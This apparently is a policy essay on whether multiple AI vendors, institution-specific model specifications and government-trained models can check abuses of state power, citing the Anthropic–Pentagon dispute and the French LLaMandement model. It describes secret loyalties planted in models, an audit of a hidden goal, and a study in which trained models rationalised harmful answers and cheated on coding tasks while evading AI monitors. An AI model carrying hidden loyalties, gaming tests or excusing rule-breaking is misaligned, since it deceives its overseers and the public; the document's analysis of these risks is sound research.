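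Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create a secret loyalty. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, he could order them to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, without any employee knowing. If the company were far ahead of its rivals, it might also be the only organisation with enough expertise to test its models. With several capable suppliers, the company's rivals would know enough to recognise the tampering.

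A government that buys AI from several companies is less likely to have only secretly loyal models, but more likely to have at least one. Suppose each of three companies has a 1% chance of supplying a secretly loyal model, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, compared with 1% for a government that buys from a single company. This trade-off is good for courts, legislatures and newspapers, because one institution with an honest model can expose what the others miss. It may be bad for an army, since the report notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

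Buying from several vendors does little to prevent singular loyalty, because the buyer wants it. A president who insists on models that put his orders first can ask every company for them. Forethought proposes other rules against this danger, for example that government AI should follow the law and that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to taking power, but expects some to be more durable, including terms of service enforced by technical means.

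### How the US government buys AI

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, signed agreements under the OneGov programme for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same year, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, reports these details in its commentary *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*.

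The government has several AI vendors, but they are not divided among the institutions that are supposed to check one another. Anthropic's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) covered the civilian executive, the legislature and the judiciary. A committee aide could be using the same model as the department the committee is investigating, and the GSA, which answers to the president, negotiated the terms for both.

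### Anthropic's two conditions

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

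In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the department now wanted the same condition from every vendor, whatever their terms had been before.

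Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

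Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

### An outage by presidential order

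The GSA immediately suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. Within days the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also cut it off or forbidden it. The last two are regulators that Congress designed to have some distance from the president. This shared outage came from one instruction by the customer, not from a failure at Anthropic.

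Having several vendors limited the damage, because an office that lost Claude could turn to ChatGPT or Gemini. But staff may not have tested the approved alternatives. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so at least some of them had presumably not done this before. The Pentagon found it even harder to replace Claude. It continued to use Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

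The order also reached beyond government offices. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that some federal contractors may have to find out where their suppliers use Anthropic's products, report that use and perhaps end it. A company can therefore lose access to a model it did not know it was using.

### Two courts and two answers

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, a concern close to the fear of secret loyalties.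 But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close".

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates to it. The law it applied did not require the department to prove malice. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

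This reasoning could apply to any AI vendor, since they all train their own models and could change the next version. At the May hearing, Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, the department can designate any AI company it chooses. Anthropic similarly argued, when it asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, that the majority had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported.

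According to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December the designation was still in force and the court had apparently not decided on a rehearing.

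By then other parts of the government were welcoming Anthropic back. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now use Anthropic's security model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's government cloud. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software vulnerabilities in four months.

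### Is a vendor's refusal a check on power?

The government has a serious argument against letting AI vendors control its lawful military uses of their systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps such control over a critical system. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That would severely limit an army, but the restrictions described in the California ruling are much narrower.

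Lin answered that the department was free to choose another vendor. The government went further and tried to bar Anthropic from dealing with other agencies and military contractors, even on work unrelated to the military. A company can accept losing one customer on principle much more easily than losing most of its business.

But the main weakness of relying on several vendors to check the government is that it can take a request one vendor refuses to another. Suppose there are four vendors, and each independently has a one-half chance of refusing a certain improper request. If the government can use only one, the request fails half the time. If it can go to any of the four, the request fails only when all four refuse, which happens 1 time in 16.

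If four institutions have each chosen their own vendor, and an abuse requires the help of all four models, the plotter needs four companies to agree. With the same numbers, that happens only 1 time in 16. So the number of companies in the market matters less than who chooses them. A Pentagon with four vendors can turn to the other three when one objects, but a court that picks its own vendor adds a company the plotter must win over.

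The vendors' answers are unlikely to be independent either, because each company has seen what happened to Anthropic. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company told the appeals court that the ruling left US firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A government can also reward a vendor that agrees. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer" in their deal. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a staff memo, but he was a rival who had just lost the business, so his remark is not much evidence either way.

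The court's account does not show that the department went on to use another company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's refusal prevented anything. The refusal did make the department's demand public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and 149 former judges joined briefs on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and two courts examined the government's reasons. In this respect the refusal worked more like a leak than like a soldier's refusal to obey. A commander has to replace disobedient soldiers one at a time, and each replacement may also refuse, but the government can replace every copy of a vendor's model by signing one contract with a competitor.

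Anthropic also had some bargaining power because its products were ahead of its rivals' and hard to replace. Amodei had productive talks at the White House about Mythos in April, while his company was suing the government. This bargaining power would shrink if the government had several equally good suppliers, which the vendor measure needs to protect against tampering and outages.

### Who tests the models

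Using several vendors gives the government some protection against a secret loyalty created inside one company, but the Foundation for American Innovation is more concerned about an actor that can put pressure on all of them. It argues that every body that can now check the government's models for hidden loyalties belongs to the executive branch, including the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies have good reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for models that favour the president or another senior official in their own branch.

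The executive can also pressure every vendor at once. It grants export licences for chips, brings antitrust cases, decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy, and requires the models it buys to be ideologically neutral. It may never need to issue an improper order, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants. The foundation cites an earlier example, in which Biden officials pressed social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court later reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

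The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office or in a new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both the government's special models and the commercial ones that most offices use, and would report to Congress. Companies might welcome this, because a vendor pressured to tamper with a model could truthfully reply that someone would discover it.

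The foundation joined a brief supporting the company in the Anthropic case, but its description of the conflict of interest is sound even without that case. Its claim that all the evaluators are in the executive branch needs only a small correction. According to the California ruling, cloud companies also test new Claude models before the Pentagon approves them, but those companies depend on government contracts too.

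One weakness of the proposed remedy is that evaluators would need extensive access to the models. In an experiment the foundation describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) found the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not. The foundation suggests that independent researchers start auditing commercial models now, while Congress considers a law. Most outside auditors can only question the models, so these early audits would probably miss the kind of tampering that matters most.

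An evaluator that answers to Congress would need companies to talk to it freely. In late November an executive order required government contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*. If the order applies to AI vendors, the executive would learn early what the evaluator was asking about. Congress might also fail to act as a counterweight when the president's party controls both houses, because the people who appoint the evaluator and receive its reports may not want to know what it finds.

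If everyone relied on a single evaluator, its mistakes would affect them all. If it overlooked a loyalty, for example, the courts, the legislature and the police would all be using models that were certified despite having it. Letting the courts run their own tests would reduce this danger, though few courts have the staff.

Even a perfect search for secret loyalties would not have settled the dispute over Claude. Hegseth made his demand openly, in a published memorandum, and a model that did everything its lawful users asked would have no secret loyalty to find. An evaluator would also need the power to test how models respond to unlawful orders, and Congress would have to say what the right response is.

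### Different vendors, different readings

Buying from several companies does bring some variety. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compared how commercial models analyse policy documents. The researchers gave each model the same detailed checklist and asked it to divide its attention among national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. They used 91 model policies, then checked the results on 883 more documents about AI governance.

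Carvão and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok about several policies, including a Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When simply asked what the rule was about, all three described it as a national security document. When given the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still identified mainly export controls. Across the whole set, Grok put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension per bill, and ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several aims.

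An agency that changes vendors may therefore unintentionally change what its staff notice in a bill. Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the differences come from training data, later training, instructions or chance, and they expect model updates to change them. They recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the results.

These differences fall far short of making the models independent. The study measures what models emphasise, and two models can emphasise different parts of a law while both misstating the same clause. The results also suggest that there are fewer distinct points of view than vendors. ChatGPT and Claude behaved alike, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, resembled Grok in giving no weight to dimensions they treated as irrelevant. A court using ChatGPT and a parliament using Claude would have different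 suppliers but might well overlook the same things.

The three models disagreed only when the researchers gave them a demanding checklist. They all gave the same answer to the short question, which a busy aide is more likely to type.

Differences in how models interpret a text do not show how they would behave under pressure. Grok and Claude may describe a surveillance bill quite differently, yet both may draft the surveillance order when an official asks for it. Researchers who tested this would have to repeat the test after the companies signed contracts allowing any lawful use.

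## Separate written rules for each institution's AI

A behaviour specification affects how a model responds when a customer asks for something the contract doesn't allow. If a ministry wants help with something improper, the model's response depends partly on that specification, so each institution could have its own. A court's model would follow rules written for courts and a police force's model would follow rules written for the police, even if both came from the same vendor. This is much cheaper than building separate models.

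### How a written rule reaches a model

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe one way to train a model on a specification. They first trained their model on documents, written by another model, that describe the rules in many settings. Then they collected answers that a model gave while it could see the rules, kept the ones that followed them, and trained their model to answer the same way without seeing the rules. Finally, another model graded their model's answers against the rules, and further training reinforced the answers that scored well. To test the method, they included a rule to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. Their model rarely chose the American cheeses before training and almost always did afterward.

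An AI's behavior can still differ from its written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models do not fully follow its specification. Training lags behind new versions of the text and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in unfamiliar cases.

When a specification acts as an instruction, its force depends on who gives it, so an institution that rents a vendor's model can write its own rules only within the vendor's limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts its own fixed rules first, then any messages OpenAI adds, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's requests. A court that builds a research tool on an OpenAI model is a developer, so it can tell the model always to set out the prisoner's case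 before the government's, and a clerk cannot override that with a request. But OpenAI can insert messages that outrank the court's, and it acknowledges that developers may not know these messages exist. Nor can the court replace the Spec with an edited copy, because the model is supposed to follow only the version used in its training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Spec. Dozens have written parts of it, and people from several departments approve the final text. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed some passages that respondents disagreed with. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026.

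Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was its main author. Anthropic had previously trained Claude on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways.

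A Lawfare essay objects to the word "constitution" for Anthropic's document, because a real constitution limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's does not set out to do that. This is fair as a description of the company's own position, since Anthropic can rewrite the text when it chooses. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. He is probably right, but a court that uses Claude then depends on rules that Anthropic can revise.

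The two companies deal with abuses of power differently. OpenAI commits to red lines that forbid anyone from using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. It says these apply to every deployment, which would include the Pentagon's, although the department now asks all its vendors to allow any lawful use. Beyond such limits, OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they considered good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. A model should therefore assume good intentions and never question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse.

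Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it shares the worry that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a ruler used to need. It wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate uses of power, as one of those people might, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether someone is using power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. A short list of things Claude must never do includes helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

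OpenAI does not want its models to act as whistleblowers on their own initiative, and Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out, at least for now. This is sensible because a model that misread a file could ruin an innocent official. But clerks who passed papers to reporters used to help keep institutions independent, and models from either company will not leak papers, whatever institution they work for.

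Neither company's rules were designed around governments as customers. Under the Spec, a ministry that builds a tool on OpenAI's model has the same standing as a shop that does so. OpenAI promises to explain to users of its consumer products the important rules behind the answers they get. It encourages, but does not require, organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same.

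Specialised models may not follow the published rules. OpenAI expects the models it deploys publicly to comply with the Spec. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, Anthropic has acknowledged that the constitution does not govern military deployments. The public may therefore not be able to read the rules for the military's AI, even though it can read those for the model a newspaper editor uses.

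### One federal standard for every vendor

The US government has set a common standard for the language models it buys. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from OMB, the president's budget office, defines both principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

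The seven-page memo works mainly by requiring vendors to disclose information, according to Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. A vendor that violates it could lose federal contracts, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo in a letter to its purchasing staff. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

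These rules bind executive agencies, not Congress, the courts or newspapers. But vendors sell much the same models to all of them, and a company that adjusts its model to keep its federal contracts probably won't maintain another version for judges. The principles are hard to object to, since courts also want truthful and nonpartisan answers. The danger is that executive branch officials could decide what the principles mean. Suppose a White House official decided that calling a detention "unlawful" before a final ruling was an ideological judgment. Every vendor with a federal contract would then have a reason to make its model more cautious about saying so, and judges, legislative aides and editors would get the same cautious answers.

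The exception for judgments that users can readily see offers some protection, because a court that openly instructs its model to present the prisoner's case first has hidden nothing in the model. The order also lets the budget office make exceptions for national security systems, so the standard may not apply to some models that security forces use.

### When two good rules conflict

Written rules often fail to settle hard cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for many such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising his board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will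 halve the company's IT costs.

Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted 1.5 or more as high. The standard deviation is 1.5 if, for example, half the models are neutral about a value (a score of 3) and the other half favour it as strongly as possible (a score of 6).

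At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. This gives some support to the hope that models that share mistakes about facts may still respond differently to an improper order. The support is limited because the researchers wrote the requests to be difficult and few of them involve an official abusing his power. Most models also gave fairly similar answers in about three-quarters of the scenarios, even though each was designed to force a choice.

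Sharing a specification did not make models behave alike. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the Spec, using three models from different companies as judges. All five complied in 76% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, but in only 18% of a sample where they disagreed strongly. All five failed in 1% of the random sample and 5% of the high-disagreement sample. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the Spec.

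The judges agreed with each other on only about 70% of the answers, often because they interpreted the rules differently. A court that writes its own specification therefore can't predict how its model will apply the rules, even if it words them carefully. Ambiguity does make models less alike, but the differences are haphazard, so a vague rule would protect a prisoner only if the police model happened to read it in his favour.

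### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues studied how much of a constitution survives when later training works against it. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-America, and prefer the listed cheeses.

The constitution had three versions, which differed mainly in the reason given for following the rules. The first gave no reason. In the second, the rules bound the model because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the rule to be pro-America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

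In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain words. Within 60 training steps, the original model went from answering 8% of the rewritten requests to answering 82%. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they answered about as often as the original model. When the researchers also kept rewarding them for following the constitution on other requests, the rate still reached 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm took about as long to change, so the rule itself did not cause the delay.

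The constitution did affect how the models justified their answers. The constitution-trained models gave 92% of their harmful answers after reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model trained with the same rewards. One constitution-trained model decided that a shiv, a homemade knife, was "just a small weapon". Showing the models the constitution again did not restore their earlier refusals.

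In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded the original model and two of the constitution-trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of test problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. On another set, AI monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. Some effects of the constitution training lasted, as those models still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the programming ones, and after the maths experiment they lied hardly more than before.

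The version of the constitution made little difference in either experiment. This somewhat weakens the case for Anthropic's decision to explain its rules to Claude, although earlier research found that explanations make models less likely to reinterpret their rules. Khursheed and colleagues used one small model, trained it once on each version, and made the rewards deliberately artificial, so their results may not hold for the large models that courts and ministries buy.

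Even so, anyone who relies on written rules should worry that a model can learn to excuse breaking them. Whoever controls a police model's later training could leave its rule against altering custody records in place but reward the model for whatever senior officers find helpful. The model might then learn to treat a false entry as a correction, and an inspector who read the specification would find it unchanged.

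### Four requests to hide one record

Suppose one of the forty strike leaders held by the interior minister is injured in his cell on the ninth day. The custody record shows the injury and that no judge has approved his detention. The ministry marks the record as restricted and sends a request to each of the four institutions, where a model handles incoming documents. It asks the court's model to remove the record from the case file and the legislature's model to leave it out of a committee briefing. It asks the newspaper's model to keep a leaked copy out of reporters' search results, and the police model to replace the entry with one saying the prisoner has moved to another facility.

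If all four models follow a shared rule to comply whenever the competent authority restricts a document, the ministry gets everything it wants, because it is the competent authority for custody records. The judge's file and the aide's briefing leave material out, the reporter's search returns nothing, and the officer's register contains a false entry. The ministry never has to ask any of these people to cooperate, so none of them has a chance to refuse.

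The outcome is different if each institution has written its own rule.

| Institution | Its own rule | What its model does | What the ministry still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Only a judge may remove a document from a case file, after hearing both sides. | Keeps the record in the file and shows the judge the request. | A judge's order |
| Legislature | List every document that a ministry wants to withhold from a committee. | Leaves out the contents but lists one withheld custody record. | A committee that asks no questions |
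| Newspaper | Treat a government restriction as information for the editor, not as an instruction. | Shows reporters the record together with the ministry's notice. | An editor who agrees to drop the story |
| Police | Restrict access on request, but never alter or delete a custody entry, and log who asked. | Closes the record to outsiders and keeps the entry. | An officer who will falsify the register by hand |

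The police model still defers to the ministry on access, rightly, because a police force has good reasons not to publish prisoners' medical details. But the entry remains, so a judge can order the police to produce it. The committee learns little, but one line about a withheld record is enough for a member to ask about it. The ministry now has to persuade a judge, a committee, an editor and an officer, who have different duties and reasons to refuse. The separate rules protect the prisoner mainly by bringing these people back into the decision.

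All this assumes that the models recognise the request's real purpose. The ministry could tell the police model that the change corrects a clerical error in the register, and a model that assumes good intentions might well make it. If all four institutions use the same base model, one well-chosen pretext might work on all of them.

Institutions that write separate rules can also end up sharing them without anyone planning it. A newspaper with two lawyers will not write its own specification if someone offers a template, and OpenAI's Spec is already in the public domain, free to copy. Suppose a government digital office publishes a template that includes a rule on confidential material, under which the model must treat a document as unavailable once the responsible authority has restricted it. Each institution rewrites the opening pages to describe its own mission but keeps that rule. When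 a ministry with that authority restricts a document, the AIs used by the courts, the legislature, the press and the security forces all treat it as unavailable.

A statute could do the same thing openly. Parliament might make it an offence to disclose a custody record that the minister has certified as secret, and models that follow local law would comply. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model that leaves something out for legal reasons must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, so the aide would at least learn that a custody record existed. But the statute could forbid this notice too. The statute would also bind judges, reporters and officers, but historically a few of them would have broken it.

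### A common minimum

Some proposals would deliberately give every institution's AI the same rules. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to obey a core set of laws even when the person they work for tells them not to. They are especially concerned about AI agents in government, because a ruler whose staff will break any law for him has little to fear from the law. Forethought would also have AI refuse to help with coups.

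If all vendors had to follow a common minimum set of rules, a government could not get around a required refusal by switching vendors. Using separate vendors does not prevent this on its own. The common minimum would also give some protection to a small police force without the staff to write its own rules.

However, a rule to follow the law is only as good as the law and the model's information about it. A law-following model that lacked the later ruling on the two-day limit would have told the captain to keep the cells locked. A ruler with a majority in parliament can also change the law, and with it the behavior of every law-following model. A ban on helping with coups does not depend on parliament in the same way, but it covers only extreme cases. Hiding one custody record is not a coup, and a model that reasons its way around the ban could treat each step towards a coup as too small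 to count.

How much a common rule helps depends on whether it can only add refusals or can also order models to comply. Suppose someone succeeds in weakening the common rule with probability 0.2, and each of the four institutions' own rules fails independently with probability 0.1. With only the common rule, all four institutions give way together one time in five. With only the separate rules, all four give way

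0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 time in 10,000. If the institutions have both, and the common rule can only forbid things, all four give way

0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002,

or 1 time in 50,000. But if the common rule can also order models to comply, as a rule of deference does, then whoever rewrites it overrides the separate rules as well, and all four can again give way one time in five.

The minimum rules common to all four institutions should be a short list of prohibitions, for example against altering custody records or helping anyone to cancel an election. The list should include no general duty to obey an authority, and each institution's own rules should remain in force beneath it. Each institution could adopt the list in its own specification and amend it by its own procedure, so that nobody could rewrite all four copies at once. But if the models misread a shared prohibition, all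 four institutions' systems might refuse lawful work during the same emergency.

### A written role and a profession

The rules for a court's AI model are based on judicial ethics. But judges behave well because they train for years, work beside colleagues who would notice if a document disappeared, and can lose their office if they break the rules, not just because they have read a code.

Models also go through training, and their makers can shape them more directly than any law school shapes a student. But Khursheed and colleagues showed that someone who controls later training can work against the earlier training in a few dozen steps, and a minister has no comparably quick way to retrain a judge. A hundred clerks who consult the same model do not get the views of a hundred colleagues, because a second copy will probably accept the same excuse as the first. Sanctions also have no obvious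 equivalent for a model. An officer who falsifies a custody register may lose his job and pension or go to prison, and fear of that helps make the rule work.

A model has some advantages over an officer under pressure, because it has no family a minister could threaten and no career a minister could advance. A court can also test its model before relying on it by sending it a thousand improper requests and counting how many it grants, which nobody can do with a police captain. But a minister can still pressure the people who can change the model's rules or training, often a few technicians whom no professional code covers.

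People around the model could supply some of what is missing. A bar association, a press council or a police complaints body could approve the specification for its own profession's model and keep every past version. The official who changes a rule could sign the change and answer for it under the same disciplinary code as a judge or an officer. The complaints body could also test the police model every month with a disguised request, such as one to falsify a record that is described as correcting a clerical error, and require the chief of police to explain each false entry.

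## Models that ministries train for parliaments and courts

An institution that only writes rules for a vendor's model depends on the vendor's training to make the model follow them. It can gain more control by downloading a published model and fine-tuning it on examples of its own work. That takes engineers and powerful computers, which finance and digital ministries often have and courts and parliaments often lack. A ministry may therefore offer to do the work, and then judges or members of parliament check the government with a model that the government trained.

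### A model that summarises amendments

One of the best documented government models comes from France's tax administration, part of the finance ministry. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model is meant to help officials process amendments to bills. French members of parliament have an almost unlimited right to propose amendments, and a single bill can attract thousands. Before the debate, officials have to send each amendment to the right ministry, look for similar ones that the government has already answered, and write a summary. The summary goes at the top of a bench memorandum, the file a minister uses to answer in the chamber.

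LLaMandement only summarizes amendments. To sort them, the tax administration used simpler programs that look for key terms and compare wording. For the 2024 finance bill, these programs assigned 94% of about 5,400 amendments to an office in under ten minutes and found similar earlier amendments for about one in six.

LLaMandement's main job is to help ministers answer Parliament, so *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) is not quite right to describe it as a model tailored to help the French Parliament consider amendments. But Gesnouin and colleagues list deputies, senators and journalists among the people who need summaries of amendments, and the tax administration has published the model for anyone to use. A small opposition party with three assistants and 5,400 amendments to read would be tempted to use it.

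For now, the National Assembly, the lower house, has its own officials to analyse budget bills. According to Lombard (2026), in *Les débats budgétaires*, finance committee officials study what each measure would change in the law, whether it is constitutional and what the existing arrangement costs. They report to the committee's general rapporteur, not to a minister. If they started working from LLaMandement's summaries, the minister and the committee could both overlook a clause that the summaries left out.

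### Fine-tuning step by step

The tax administration started from Llama 2, a family of models published by the American company Meta. It first tried the largest version, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to see how well a model did without special training. It chose smaller versions for fine-tuning, with 7 and 13 billion, which are cheaper to run.

The 15,397 training examples came from SIGNALE, the government's system for managing amendments. Each example paired an amendment to a 2023 bill with the summary that an official had written for a minister's file. The bills covered subjects such as military spending, green industry and the budget. The researchers removed pairs with missing or poor summaries.

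During training, the model reads an amendment and predicts the official's summary one fragment at a time. Whenever it gives a low probability to the fragment the official wrote, the training program slightly adjusts some of the model's numbers to make that fragment more likely. After thousands of examples, the model has picked up the officials' habits, such as summarising an amendment in one neutral sentence that begins with a verb and keeps the important figures.

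The researchers did not adjust Llama 2's original numbers at all. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small correction beside them. A language model stores most of its numbers in large tables. If W is one of these tables, LoRA replaces it with

W + (α / r) × B × A,

where B and A are two narrow tables that training fills in. The number r is their width, and α sets how much the correction counts. The tax administration set r to 64 and α to 16. A typical table in the 13-billion version of Llama 2 has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. B and A together have only about 655,000. In the whole model, training set about 50 million numbers, equal to 0.4% of the total.

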